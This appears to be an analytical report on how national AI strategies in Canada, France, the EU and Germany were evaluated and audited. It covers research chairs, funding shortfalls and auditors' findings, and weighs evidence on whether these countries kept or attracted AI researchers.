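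Among the AI chairs, 42% said their research would not have occurred without CIFAR's money, compared with 24% of researchers in CIFAR's general programs who answered a similar question in 2022. A higher figure makes sense because the chairs' funding is larger and pays for students. But the chairs are among the country's leading AI researchers, and in the same 2022 survey, 43 of 51 also had grants from the federal research councils. Many of the 42% probably meant that these particular projects would not have occurred, rather than that they would have stopped their research altogether.

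Self-reports are still useful because they can separate companies that say they would have canceled their projects from those that say they would have waited, which a count of jobs cannot do. They also tend to overstate how much projects depended on the money, so an evaluator can treat the 62 as a rough ceiling on the jobs in projects that truly depended on it, and then estimate how much to add for the others.

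Recipients' complaints deserve more trust than their praise, because they depend on the department for funding and had little to gain by inventing problems. They told the department's evaluators that the strategy's computing project was running one to two years late, that staff turnover in the department was high, that nobody coordinated the different programs, and that the institutes could not meet demand from smaller companies. All three recommendations in the second evaluation came from such complaints, and they are sensible. Two are for better coordination and one is for dedicated support for CIFAR's international work.

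### What the evaluators admitted

Both reports acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of the strategy, and in both cases the evaluators responded by asking the recipients again. In 2022 they wrote that other funders and related programs could make the federal contribution hard to measure, so they worded the interview questions to let people estimate the extra effect themselves. In the second evaluation, they noted that there were many other federal AI initiatives, so they explored the specific impact of the funding "with various ecosystem stakeholders".

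The second report lists only two limitations: attribution was difficult, and some projects were still new. It omits the 2022 warning about biased respondents, although its interviewees were much the same kind of people.

Attributing results to individual programs is a large problem. A company could get a cluster grant, a researcher from Mitacs (which pays half the cost of such placements) and testing money from the National Research Council's CAD 100 million AI program, all for one product. Each program could then report the product and the resulting jobs as its own, so adding up the programs' reports would count them three times.

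Other evaluators have used comparison groups for this kind of support. Bartle and Morris (2010) matched companies in a business assistance program with similar companies that got no help, and found a statistically significant effect. Statistics Canada's *The impact of business innovation and growth support on employment and revenue* made a similar comparison outside AI. Manufacturers with federal support increased employment by 1.8% a year over three years, while employment at unsupported ones fell. Revenue at the supported manufacturers also grew 4.6 percentage points a year faster. As with Britain's research grants, part of the gap may reflect which companies win support, but an analyst can at least adjust for size, industry and earlier growth.

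A comparison group would have been feasible for the institutes, though not for every part of the AI strategy. The institutes' 674 industry partners are enough for a decent comparison, and the evaluators could have taken employment and revenue from official records without needing a reply from any partner. The 45 cluster projects are too few to distinguish a modest effect from the normal variation in small companies' results, and there is no obvious match for a world-famous professor.

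According to ISED's *Global Innovation Clusters by the numbers*, 42.8% of the small and medium-sized companies in cluster projects are high-growth firms by revenue, against 6.8% nationally. A gap like this could exist even if the clusters had no effect on growth, because ambitious technology companies are far more likely to join innovation projects than the corner shops and dental practices that the national average also includes. The two figures are also from different years, 2022 for the clusters and 2021 for the national average.

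### New targets in 2026

Canada launched a new strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026, according to the government's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers answering questions in Parliament. The targets in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) are much larger than those of the first two phases. The government intends to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through the adoption of AI by 2031, as well as up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people, and to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

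The target of "up to 250,000" jobs is almost impossible to miss because it sets no minimum. It is also hard to check. The department's evaluators found 162 jobs at 45 projects but could not determine to within 100 how many were due to the program.

The adoption target is much better, because it has a baseline, a date and a statistics agency to measure it, and it is ambitious enough that Canada could miss it. But the second evaluation put the share of Canadian firms using AI at 4.7% in 2024, while the new strategy gives 12% for the year to mid-2025. If the two figures measure the same thing, adoption more than doubled in about a year, before the new strategy existed. Otherwise, officials will need to settle on one definition before they can claim any progress towards the 60% target.

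## What public auditors found in France and the European Union

Unlike Canada's industry department, which evaluated its own AI strategy, public audit offices do not answer to the ministries whose spending they check. In France, the Cour des comptes reported on the research part of the national strategy in April 2023 and on the whole strategy in November 2025. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU uses its budget, reported in May 2024 on the AI plans that the European Commission and the member states agreed in 2018 and 2021.

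### How an audit works

Members of the French court have a legal status that guarantees their independence. For the 2025 report, the court notified the ministries and agencies in February. From March to May, its auditors reviewed files and visited about twenty organizations. They also interviewed about fifty people at length. One auditor led the work, a second checked its quality, and a panel of the court debated the draft. Much of this process resembles the Canadian evaluation, but the Canadian evaluators relied on performance data from the organizations that received the money, while the French auditors could examine the accounts.

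The court also sends its provisional findings to the officials responsible and must consider their answers before finalizing a finding. It then prints the ministers' replies at the back of the report. The EU's auditors likewise publish the Commission's replies with their own report, so readers can see where the two sides disagree and why. This right of reply probably also steers auditors toward findings that a ministry can't easily dispute, such as dates and payments.

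### Where the French money went

The French state committed about 17% less to the first phase of its strategy than it had planned, but the shifts between the parts were much larger:

| Part of the strategy | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | +32% |
| Defense and security | 410 | 366 | −11% |
| Government services and data | 154 | 204 | +32% |
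| Business and industry | 390 | 114 | −71% |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 | −100% |

The armed forces ministry managed the defense money separately, and the Cour des comptes found that this money was never really integrated into the strategy. The ministry might well have spent much of it even without the strategy, since it was putting an average of €100 million a year into AI projects under its own multi-year budget law. If so, more than a quarter of the first phase's funding is of little use in judging what the strategy added.

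The auditors had access to the accounts, but nobody had kept a complete set. The government had drawn on existing funds so that it could start quickly. When a general innovation fund pays for a hospital's image-analysis software, somebody has to decide whether that counts as AI strategy money. Such decisions caused the largest gaps between the court's figures and the government's. Private contributions were even harder to measure. Officials had announced varying sums without a rigorous method, and the court could not establish a reliable figure, so the €500 million of private money in France's 2018 announcement cannot be confirmed.

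In 2023 the court recommended a single budget document for the whole AI policy. Officials now have one for the strategy's second phase, which they fund entirely from France 2030, a large state investment plan, but they still have none for all public spending on AI. By the end of 2024, France 2030 as a whole had committed €3.4 billion to AI, more than three times the second phase's budget. Any later success of French AI therefore could not be credited to the strategy alone.

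### Indicators that officials stopped following

The April 2023 audit covered research and higher education, according to Sorbonne University's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). One of its main findings was that officials had gradually stopped tracking the indicators for monitoring the strategy and had not replaced them.

More than twenty organizations had a direct role in steering or delivering the first phase, and not all of those roles were clearly defined. The national coordinator's staff was essentially one deputy. The coordinator's office also moved from a digital agency under the prime minister to the economy ministry in March 2020, a few months after the first coordinator's term had ended. A team of two could easily have neglected to collect figures from so many organizations.

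The government chose new indicators only in 2024, six years into the strategy:

- the number of people who earn a degree or certificate in AI through the strategy's programs, with a target of 50,000 for 2025 and 400,000 for 2030
- the position of French research institutions in international AI rankings, with the aim of leading the EU
- the total money that French AI startups raise, also with the aim of leading the EU
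- the share of companies with more than ten staff that use AI, with separate targets for custom systems (7%, then 20%) and ready-made ones (15%, then 40%)

The number of graduates is a program output that officials can count. France could reach first place in the EU on rankings or fundraising because Germany had a bad year, and investors decide how much startups raise. Business adoption is a real outcome, but the state budgeted just €10 million for it in the second phase, so a rise from 15% to 40% would be very weak evidence of the strategy's effect.

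The coordinator relied more on expert advice than on indicators, which might quickly have gone out of date. That concern is fair for indicators of the technology itself, since few people in 2018 would have thought to count French language models. But the number of funded doctoral students who finish, or the months between an announcement and the first payment, would have been as useful to measure in 2023 as in 2018.

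### The 3IA institutes

The main product of the first phase was four university-hosted research institutes known as 3IA, short for "interdisciplinary institutes of artificial intelligence". They have 150 research chairs, with 48 in Paris, 47 in Nice, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. The state also funded 43 chairs elsewhere in 2020, about 300 doctoral contracts and around a hundred doctorates in partnership with companies.

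President Macron announced the strategy in March 2018. An international jury picked the four institutes in April 2019, and the state signed agreements with them in the summer of 2020. They did not get fully under way until 2021, the year before the first phase was due to end. The Cour des comptes noted that, because AI was changing so quickly, research plans selected in 2019 risked being obsolete by the time the work started.

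The court also criticized the jury for weighing the merits of each proposal more than the strength of the institution behind it, unlike a private investor, and for turning down Paris-Saclay, a major research university. Judging proposals has advantages, since a strong university can submit a weak plan. But the state selected Paris-Saclay in the next competition, which suggests that rejecting it the first time was at least not an obvious decision.

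Inria, the national computer science institute, estimates that in four years the network and its partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinates the research part of the strategy and originally led the Paris institute, so it is partly reporting on its own work, as the Canadian institutes did. Most of the 500 researchers were probably in France already, because the institutes built on existing teams and only 8% of the chairs, about 12 of the 150, are international. Recruitment from abroad fell short of the government's ambitions. The auditors do credit the institutes with starting to organize AI as a discipline, which had no recognized place in French universities.

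In 2023 the court judged that the institutes' four-year funding was too short, especially compared with that of their German equivalents. The government responded with a new competition, "IA Clusters", which would turn the four institutes and five other university groups into nine centers. It announced the competition in November 2021, received the bids about a year later and committed the first funds at the end of 2024. Temporary funding kept the institutes running in the meantime.

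While the universities waited, the government cut the clusters' budget from €450 million to €360 million and the funding period from seven years to five. The total fell by 20%, as the auditors report, but average annual funding rose from about €64 million to €72 million. The universities mainly lost two years of funding, which matters to research groups that hire doctoral students for three or four years at a time.

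The clusters' money mostly pays for temporary contracts and part-time teaching. A university can't build a lasting degree program that way, because it can't offer a senior researcher a permanent job on a five-year grant. Germany funded professorships instead. France planned €40 million for chairs on condition that universities create permanent posts, but it had committed none of the money by mid-2025, and the program moved to the strategy's third phase.

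Private funding is a more encouraging sign. The competition required companies to contribute at least 20% on top of the state's funding, and the contributions in the nine clusters' financing plans range from exactly 20% in Toulouse to more than 200% in Paris-Saclay and Nice. The auditors take this as evidence of real demand. It is decent evidence, since companies rarely promise money to projects they consider worthless, but they still have to pay what they planned.

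### The training that never happened

The 3IA institutes did some teaching on their own initiative, but the state never started its program for higher education below doctoral level. It also canceled a €77 million research program on digital technology in education, after more than two years of work and the prime minister's announcement of its launch in October 2021. The auditors estimate this set back the planned work on AI in schools and universities by several years.

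In 2023 the court asked the higher education ministry to forecast how many teachers and lecturers with AI training the country would need. Two years later, the ministry had not done it.

The second phase did include training. The clusters aim to produce about 101,600 graduates and trainees a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. A separate skills program aims to train 120,000 people by 2028 and give another 245,000 a basic introduction. The auditors could not separate future AI specialists from students of other subjects whose courses cover AI's effect on their industry. Future auditors could find that the target of 120,000 had been met and still not know whether France had trained many more people who can build AI systems.

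### A second phase without a look back

The government announced the second phase in November 2021 without an overall evaluation of the first. It had no consolidated accounts to base one on and had let its indicators lapse, so an evaluation would have been difficult, but that is also a reason to have tried. The money then shrank at every stage:

| Stage of the second phase | State money (€ million) | Share of the announcement |
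|---|---|---|
| Announced, November 2021 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Budgeted | 1,055 | 70% |
| Committed by June 30, 2025 | 830 | 55% |
| Paid by June 30, 2025 | 289 | 19% |

The auditors found that by mid-2025 the state had paid out 35% of the money committed, or 27% of the budget.

Most programs began one to three years after the government announced them. Any decision above €15 million needed approval from a committee of senior officials and then from the prime minister, which took months, and ministers liked to save confirmations for annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair. Some of the delay also came from repeated rounds of questions to applicants, which are a normal part of careful selection. A low payment rate doesn't prove that money was wasted. The clusters' grants run for five years and started at the end of 2024, so most of that money should still be unpaid. The 35% payment rate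 is good evidence that the phase was late, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the programs.

More seriously, the Cour des comptes concluded that business use of AI had not accelerated as expected, although the purpose of the phase was to spread AI through the economy. Research and higher education received 65% of the budget and business adoption received 1%, the €10 million mentioned earlier, so an acceleration was unlikely.

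In February 2025 the government launched a third phase, again without thoroughly evaluating the earlier ones. The court asked for that evaluation and for a detailed comparison with other countries' AI policies, which the government had also not made.

### The EU's €20 billion targets

The EU's auditors faced a different problem, because the Commission controls only a small part of the money it set targets for. Their audit covered coordination and regulation from 2018 to 2023, measures to help companies deploy AI after the 2018 plan, and research funding from 2014 to 2022 (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*). It excluded the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.

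The 2018 plan called for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI across the EU from 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year for the next decade, triple the annual rate of the first period. The EU budget was supposed to supply €1.5 billion (7.5%) of the investment in the first period and €1 billion a year (5%) from 2021 to 2027. Member states and companies would have to invest the rest.

Nobody could check whether the EU met its AI investment targets. The European Court of Auditors found that the plans did not make clear how much each member state would contribute, and that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring investment. The targets were also vague about which spending counted. Suppose a French carmaker spends €10 million on a driver-assistance system from a German supplier that developed it with an EU grant. The €20 billion target could include the carmaker's spending,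 the supplier's spending and the grant, or only one of them. The Commission also did not update the targets after 2018, although they were meant to last until about 2030.

The Commission could say more about its own 5%, but the figures conflict. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the auditors found that the EU had underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021–2027, started late. In its replies to the audit, the Commission reported offering more than €3 billion for AI in calls for proposals in 2021 and 2022, well above the planned €1 billion a year. That total included a second program, Digital Europe. Horizon Europe's main work program was published only in June 2021, so funding may have started late and then caught up.

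### The auditors' criticisms and the Commission's replies

The auditors' recommendations had eight parts. The Commission accepted four and rejected four:

| Criticism | Recommendation | Commission's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Investment targets vague and unchanged since 2018 | Reassess and justify them by mid-2025 | Accepted: after generative AI, the 2018 target is no longer a useful benchmark |
| Member states' contributions unclear | Agree national investment targets | Rejected: countries would duplicate popular research and neglect the rest |
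| No systematic monitoring of the plans | Monitor progress regularly from 2025 | Accepted: will do so with the OECD |
| Little capital for AI companies | Evaluate whether a dedicated scheme is needed | Rejected: a scheme would reduce flexibility, overlap with others and cost more to run |
| Slow infrastructure | Give small firms a single access point by mid-2026 | Accepted: regional digital innovation hubs will do this |
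| No consistent record of AI spending | Label AI spending across the EU budget | Rejected: the rules provide no data for this, and it would burden recipients |
| No AI-specific performance indicators | Set measurable targets and track them | Rejected: existing indicators suffice, and AI changes too fast |
| No follow-up after projects end | Monitor results afterward | Accepted: a questionnaire one to four years after the grant |

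Some of the rejections make the accepted recommendations hard to carry out. The Commission agreed to set a well-founded investment target and monitor progress toward it, but refused to label AI spending across the EU budget, which is the part of the total it can best measure. It does label AI projects within Horizon Europe. Its objection to going further is partly reasonable, because labeling takes time for everyone who receives EU money, and the EU's institutions had agreed to track only climate, biodiversity and gender equality spending across the budget. Engineers also tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine, so consistent labeling would need a definition that people keep applying after that happens.

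The Commission's reply on capital for companies is weaker. The auditors had asked it to evaluate whether a dedicated scheme was needed. The Commission refused on the grounds that such a scheme would be inefficient, which is what the evaluation would have tested.

The auditors and the European Commission also disagreed about the European Innovation Council, an EU body that gives grants to young technology companies and buys shares in them. The auditors looked at share purchases paid out by the end of 2022 and found no significant contribution to European AI. The Commission blamed a difficult start and cited €105 million for 2019–2020 and €440 million for 2021–2023. Those sums include grants, and investments that the Council had proposed but not necessarily paid. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission gives €550 million for 2018–2023 and calls all of it equity (share purchases). That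 is suspiciously close to €545 million, the sum of the two figures that included grants. The auditors' finding looks right for share purchases paid out by the end of 2022, and the Commission may be right that things improved in 2023.

The Commission wrote that the 2018 EU plan had evidently succeeded because 23 member states had adopted national AI strategies. The auditors noted that four countries had none and judged that the Commission's coordination had "limited effects", since the Commission lacked the governance tools and information to do more. Adopting a strategy is also an output rather than an outcome, and some governments would have adopted one without the EU plan. France, for example, launched its strategy in March 2018, before the plan existed.

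The infrastructure included testing facilities where companies can try out AI products before selling them, shared data collections, and an online platform offering AI tools to researchers and firms. The auditors found that all of it had been slow to start. The Commission replied that such a system takes years to build and that the testing facilities and innovation hubs were fully operational as of March 2024, two months before the audit came out and more than five years after the first plan. The Commission also reported that the platform had 193,510 "AI assets", but it did not report how many people had used them.

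The auditors' finding most relevant to outcomes is that the EU funded AI research from 2014 onward without systematically checking, after a project ended, whether anybody used the results. They also found that AI projects produced fewer patents than the research program as a whole. Patents are a poor measure in a field where researchers often publish their code for free, but nobody had collected a better one. Pingen adds that the Commission was inconsistent about when recipients could transfer the rights to their results outside the EU. Under Horizon Europe, recipients must report publicly on any results they have not exploited within a year of the grant's end. The Commission expected to start assessing the first finished projects in 2025–2026.

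The Council of the EU (2024), where the member states' governments meet, formally welcomed the audit that November. The governments had little to lose by doing so, because the Commission had already rejected the recommendation to give each of them an investment target.

### Judging effects without a comparison

Auditors can prove that the French state committed nothing to a €128 million program, that a payment came three years late, or that officials stopped updating an indicator. None of these findings requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Audits are the best evidence in this area on delivery, money and monitoring, partly because auditors follow up on their recommendations. In 2025 the Cour des comptes checked its seven recommendations from 2023 and found that the government had carried out four, partly carried out two and ignored one. Britain's progress reports on its AI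 Sector Deal included no equivalent check.

The auditors' evidence on effects looks much more like the Canadian evaluators'. The court concluded in 2023 that giving priority to research had kept France from falling behind. That conclusion depends on how France would have done without the strategy, and the court had no comparison country or group of universities from which to estimate this. In 2025 the court described the network of researchers, companies and investors that had formed around French AI as one of the strategy's main achievements, citing the opinion of many participants and observers. They may be right, but many of the participants had received money from the strategy.

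The EU's auditors compared the EU with the United States and China and found that it had failed to match the leaders in accelerating investment. By one estimate, the EU's investment gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. This comparison shows how far the EU was from its ambitions, but not whether its plans worked. American investment could have grown faster no matter what the Commission did with a few hundred million euros a year, and the gap might have been wider without the plans.

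The French report contains one measured outcome, which came from the economy ministry, not the auditors. In about a dozen "AI Challenges", the state helped ten companies and seven public bodies get AI systems built for their problems. The ministry later found that these sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. Even without a comparison group, this rate sets an upper limit on the adoption the program could have caused.

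The competition for the 3IA institutes might have let an evaluator compare the universities that won with those that narrowly lost, using their publications, doctoral students and company partnerships over the following years. But in 2020 the state gave many of its 43 separate chairs to groups outside the winning institutes, including Paris-Saclay, and in 2024 it brought those groups into the clusters alongside the winners. The losers therefore can no longer serve as a comparison group without support. Comparing the two groups could still show whether concentrating money in a few institutes did more than spreading chairs across universities, which the French government needs to know before it funds the next round.

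## Where AI researchers work: talent records

Neither the French auditors nor the Canadian evaluators measured how many researchers their country kept. Other analysts have been able to try because researchers publish under their own names and most list their degrees and employers online. The evidence matters most for Canada, whose strategy began as a response to American firms hiring away its professors and students.

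### How analysts track researchers

The best-known record is the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank. Its analysts record where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, earned their first degrees, did graduate study and work now. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the first edition, reports a sample of about 700 researchers whose papers were randomly chosen from the 2019 conference.

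The country MacroPolo records as an AI researcher's place of work depends on whether it uses the researcher's location or the employer's headquarters. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) uses location for some figures and headquarters for others. A researcher who studied in Beijing, took her doctorate in Toronto and now works at an American company's laboratory in Montreal would therefore be counted in Canada in some charts and in the United States in others. MacroPolo would record her origin as Chinese, because it infers origin from the first degree. The earlier *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used headquarters throughout, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. Under that rule, a professor who leaves a Montreal university for an American laboratory in the same city counts as a loss to Canada. The choice also matters for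 France, which, according to the Cour des comptes, hosts more research and decision centers of the world's AI leaders than any other European country.

The tracker also misses people who don't publish. The blog post suggests that many of China's best AI researchers work at large technology companies and rarely appear at such conferences. At least some of MacroPolo's figures may also overcount, because they include current graduate students, who may leave the country as soon as they finish.

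LinkedIn profiles cover more people than publication records do, including engineers who never write a paper. In its review of AI in Germany, the OECD used them to compare how many members with AI skills entered and left each country. It found that Germany gained more than it lost between 2019 and 2022. But members choose which skills to list, and a web developer who adds "machine learning" to a profile before moving to Berlin counts as much as a leading professor who leaves for Stanford. A country could therefore show a net gain while losing its best researchers.

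Surveys can collect people's reasons for moving, which papers and profiles can't show. For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues contacted 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and another top conference in the autumn of 2019, and 524 (17%) answered. They asked which countries the respondents had a better than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among respondents living outside each country, 58% named the United States, 35% the United Kingdom, 28% Canada and 16% France. These figures measure intentions, the 25% threshold is low, and people who were thinking of moving may have been more willing to answer. Only 22 respondents lived in Canada, too few to say much about who was planning to leave.

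### More chairs, a smaller share

Canada's official count of funded research chairs has risen. CIFAR, which runs the program, counted 80 in December 2019 (Davidson, 2019, *Canada’s top international AI talent grows to 80*). ISED counted 113 in 2021–22, 121 in 2022–23 and 129 in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 by March 2026. In ISED's survey, 61% of the chairs who replied, or about 44 people, said they had considered a research position abroad. The evaluators took this as evidence that the program helps attract and keep researchers.

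The same finding in the evaluation also cites MacroPolo's tracker, which shows the opposite trend. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*, adds figures from the tracker on people who did their graduate studies in Canada:

| Measure | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's share of the "most elite" AI researchers | 10% | 3% |
| Canada's rank by that share | 2nd | 6th |
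| Top researchers with Canadian graduate training who were still in Canada | 50% | 37.5% |
| Top researchers with Canadian graduate training who worked in the United States | 25% | 43.8% |

The evaluators said Canada ranked lower because its research capacity had grown, but more slowly than other countries'. That may be true, but MacroPolo's samples for the two years differ so much that the fall from 10% to 3% is weak evidence for it.

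### The elite group grew fivefold

The tracker's "most elite" researchers are those whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation. There were 36 oral papers in 2019, according to Synced's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019), and 184 in the main program in 2022, according to NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022). Accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 2,671 over the same period, so the share chosen for oral presentation grew from about 2.5% to 6.9%.

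The 36 papers were 0.5% of those submitted in 2019, and the 184 were 1.9% of those submitted in 2022. This probably explains why the Canadian evaluators call the group the top 0.5% of researchers, while MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls it the top 2%. Each label fits one of the years, and the comparison between them is between a very narrow group and one nearly four times as wide.

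Canada's 10% in 2019 amounts to three or four papers. If the organizers had made two or three of them posters instead, Canada's share would have been about 3%, as it was in 2022. The 2022 figure is more reliable because it is based on five times as many papers. It is fairly safe to say that Canada had around 3% of this group in 2022, but the evidence that it ever had 10% is much weaker.

The number of elite researchers in Canada may have risen. If each paper had four authors and MacroPolo looked at all of them, as it did for the 2018 conference, Canada's elite authors rose from about 14 to about 22 while its share fell by two-thirds. But those 22 come from a wider group, so the increase wouldn't show that Canada had more researchers who met the 2019 standard.

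Elissa Strome, who heads the AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the data mainly reflected the rise of China, whose share of the elite group went from almost nothing to 12%. That rise can explain the American result. If China takes 12% of the total and every other country shrinks in proportion, the United States falls from 65% to 57%, which is what MacroPolo found. But Canada would have fallen only from 10% to about 9%. The remaining six points of Canada's decline must have another cause, such as the small 2019 sample or real losses.

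The figures on graduates are the closest the Canadian evidence comes to a retention rate, and they look bad. However, the 2022 shares exactly match 6 and 7 people out of 16, so the group could have been as small as 16, though 32 or 48 would also fit. With 16 people, the fall from half to 37.5% would amount to two more researchers taking jobs elsewhere. The 2019 and 2022 figures also describe different people, whom MacroPolo selected because they had a paper at that year's conference, so they leave out anyone who stayed in Canada but stopped publishing.

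### Why filled chairs are not a retention rate

The number of filled chairs in Canada rose from 113 to 129, but the evaluation gives no figure for departures. The increase would be the same if CIFAR had appointed 16 people and lost nobody, or appointed 50 and lost 34.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented program | First three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs at the start | 80 | 100 |
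| Holders who left the country | 8 | 30 |
| New appointments | 28 | 46 |
| Chairs at the end | 100 | 116 |
| Retention rate of those holding chairs at the start | 90% | 70% |

The ministry in charge could accurately report growth in both periods, even though the rate at which researchers left would have tripled.

Suppose this ministry surveys the 70 original chair holders who stayed through the second period, and 42 of them (60%) say they had considered a job abroad. Counting those 42 as successes would ignore the 30 people who left, who had also considered a job abroad but weren't surveyed. In all, 72 people had considered a job abroad, and 30 of them left. The survey would have given the same 60% if nobody had left and 60 of the 100 had considered a job abroad.

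Canada's 61% has this problem because everyone who answered had chosen Canada. It shows that the chairs work in an international job market, which is unsurprising, but not how many of their colleagues took jobs abroad or whether the 44 respondents it counts had actual offers. Just 19% of respondents said they had considered only the CIFAR position. The survey went to 120 chairs, fewer than the 129 in the latest annual count, possibly in part because a few had left.

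An actual retention rate would be easy to calculate. CIFAR lists its chairs by name, so an analyst could look up where each of the 80 chairs from December 2019 works now. The same could be done for students. The chairs supervised 254 graduates in 2022–23 and 310 in 2023–24, against a target of 160 a year by 2026, but the evaluation doesn't report where they found jobs. This omission matters more than the missing data on chairs, because the strategy began out of fear of losing students.

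### France: few arrivals

France's research bodies aimed first to keep AI researchers from leaving and then, if possible, to bring some back or recruit others from abroad. Few came from abroad, despite the "Choose France" recruitment scheme, and only 8% of the 3IA chairs are international. According to the Cour des comptes, some of those involved blamed uncompetitive salaries and a lack of help with settling in.

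This evidence covers arrivals, but France's first aim was to keep its own researchers. It could have kept most of them while recruiting hardly anyone from abroad. This part of the policy may have gone well, but the auditors give no departure rate to confirm it.

### Germany's hundred professorships

Bitkom, the digital industry's association, was skeptical about Germany's target of 100 additional AI professorships, and in Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020) described the road to it as hard and argued that joining the top league would take more than extra professorships. The target itself turned out to be easy. According to the OECD, Germany reached it in 2022, three years early, and filled the eventual 150 posts by these routes:

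| Route | Professorships | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and state tenure-track program, open to all subjects | 85 | 57% |
| AI competence centers at universities | 24 | 16% |
| Humboldt professorships for AI | 18 | 12% |
| Joint appointments with research institutes | 15 | 10% |
| Programs of the German Research Foundation | 8 | 5% |

The largest source of professorships under Germany's AI strategy was a tenure-track program that the federal government and the states launched in 2016, two years before the strategy, to fund 1,000 professorships for early-career researchers in any field. In 2020, the research minister reported 28 filled posts, 15 of them from this program. The AfD, an opposition party, raised this in parliament that year and cited a press report that one of the 28 was a chair in civil and technology law.

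In its answer, *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, the German government confirmed the figure of 15. It argued that it had funded AI for many years, that the strategy was a framework for existing measures as well as new ones, and that leaving out successful older programs would distort the picture. That is a reasonable way to describe all state support for AI, but it doesn't fit the word "additional". If universities would have created all 85 tenure-track posts in AI anyway, the strategy added at most 65 professorships and missed its target. But universities chose the subjects, and some probably chose AI because the strategy had made it attractive. Assuming that the other routes depended entirely on the strategy, the true number of additional professorships is between 65 and 150.

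The Humboldt professorships are the best evidence on recruitment from abroad, because only leading researchers working outside Germany are eligible, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Seven Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence to the Government of Germany*. At least 12% of the 150 professors came from abroad, compared with 8% of the French chairs, although the German figure could include Germans returning from jobs abroad and the French figure might exclude returning French researchers. The government had planned 30 Humboldt professorships in AI by 2024. It had 18 by 2023, and a government answer to the Bundestag records only nine in 2024 across all fields, fewer than the 12 AI posts still needed.

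Bavaria, which ran its own program of AI appointments, publishes more about where people came from. The state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) reports that 57% of its AI appointees had worked outside Bavaria and 23% outside the EU, and it concludes that the program is lastingly reversing the brain drain. The 57% includes people who moved from elsewhere in Germany, such as Hamburg or Berlin, and so did not add to the number of AI researchers in the country. The 23% is a gain for Germany, but showing that the brain drain is reversing would also require data on how many researchers left.

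As of July 2024, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Monitoring*, a government-backed set of indicators, still listed 150 additional professorships funded since 2019. This is a running total of posts funded, so it would not fall if the professors moved abroad.

### What makes researchers move

In the survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 91% of respondents chose a country's professional opportunities and environment as an important factor, more than chose any other. Majorities also chose lifestyle and culture, politics, and personal relations. The professional category could include a salary, good colleagues or a large computer, so the survey doesn't show which of these a government should pay for.

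Visa rules matter less, but governments can change them more easily. Just under half of the respondents considered immigration rules important. Among those living in the United States, 69% said that visa problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research there, but it was still by far the most popular destination. Researchers seem willing to put up with a lot of paperwork for the right job, but Germany can't count on that. Universities and research centers told the OECD that slow, complicated procedures had made it hard to hire academics from outside the EU, partly because immigration offices and consulates still sent each other paper files by mail. A new immigration law, which began taking effect in stages in November 2023, should help.

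The French complaint is the most direct evidence on pay. Canada's figures suggest why chairs can't match a company's offer. CIFAR had allocated CAD 86.5 million for recruiting and retaining researchers when it had 80 chairs, which is at most CAD 1.1 million each, or about CAD 216,000 a year over a five-year term. Much of that goes to students rather than the professor. A chair also provides freedom and a research group, which are worth far more to someone who wants to be a professor than to someone who doesn't.

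Interviewees also told the Canadian evaluators that access to computing power at the institutes helps attract talent. *Summit Meeting of Alexander von Humboldt Professors*, published by JARA, a research alliance in Aachen and Jülich, reports that Humboldt professors who had already moved to Germany urged the government to build AI computing and data centers. The lack of such centers evidently hadn't stopped them from coming, but it could affect whether they stay.

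Germany has since improved its offers. In 2025 it increased the funding for each Humboldt professorship, as the Humboldt Foundation announced in *More attractive funding for cutting-edge research* (2025), and that July it started a program to bring in researchers from abroad with at least 1,000 grants. Applicants must have done research abroad for several years and still be there when they apply, so the total won't include people who already worked in Germany. But the program covers all fields, so the total won't show how many AI researchers came, and it will again leave out those who leave.

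### Did the strategies slow the losses?

The strategies may have prevented a much larger loss of researchers. The number of Canadian chairs kept growing in a highly competitive market, and Canada still attracts more top researchers than it produces, with 3% of MacroPolo's 2022 sample working there and 2% having earned their first degree there. However, Canada was already attractive before 2017, and no one has compared the chairholders with similar professors who didn't receive a chair.

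The other view is that private salaries outweighed anything a government could offer. The share of Canadian-trained researchers working in the United States rose from a quarter to almost 44%, which supports this view, especially since researchers in general were moving less. MacroPolo found that 42% of top-tier researchers worked outside the country of their first degree in 2022, 13 percentage points fewer than in 2019. But the tracker has no salary data, and graduates may go to California for the colleagues. It also provides little evidence of how the strategies coped with the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT, because its 2022 data come from papers written before the boom, for a conference that opened the week OpenAI released ChatGPT.

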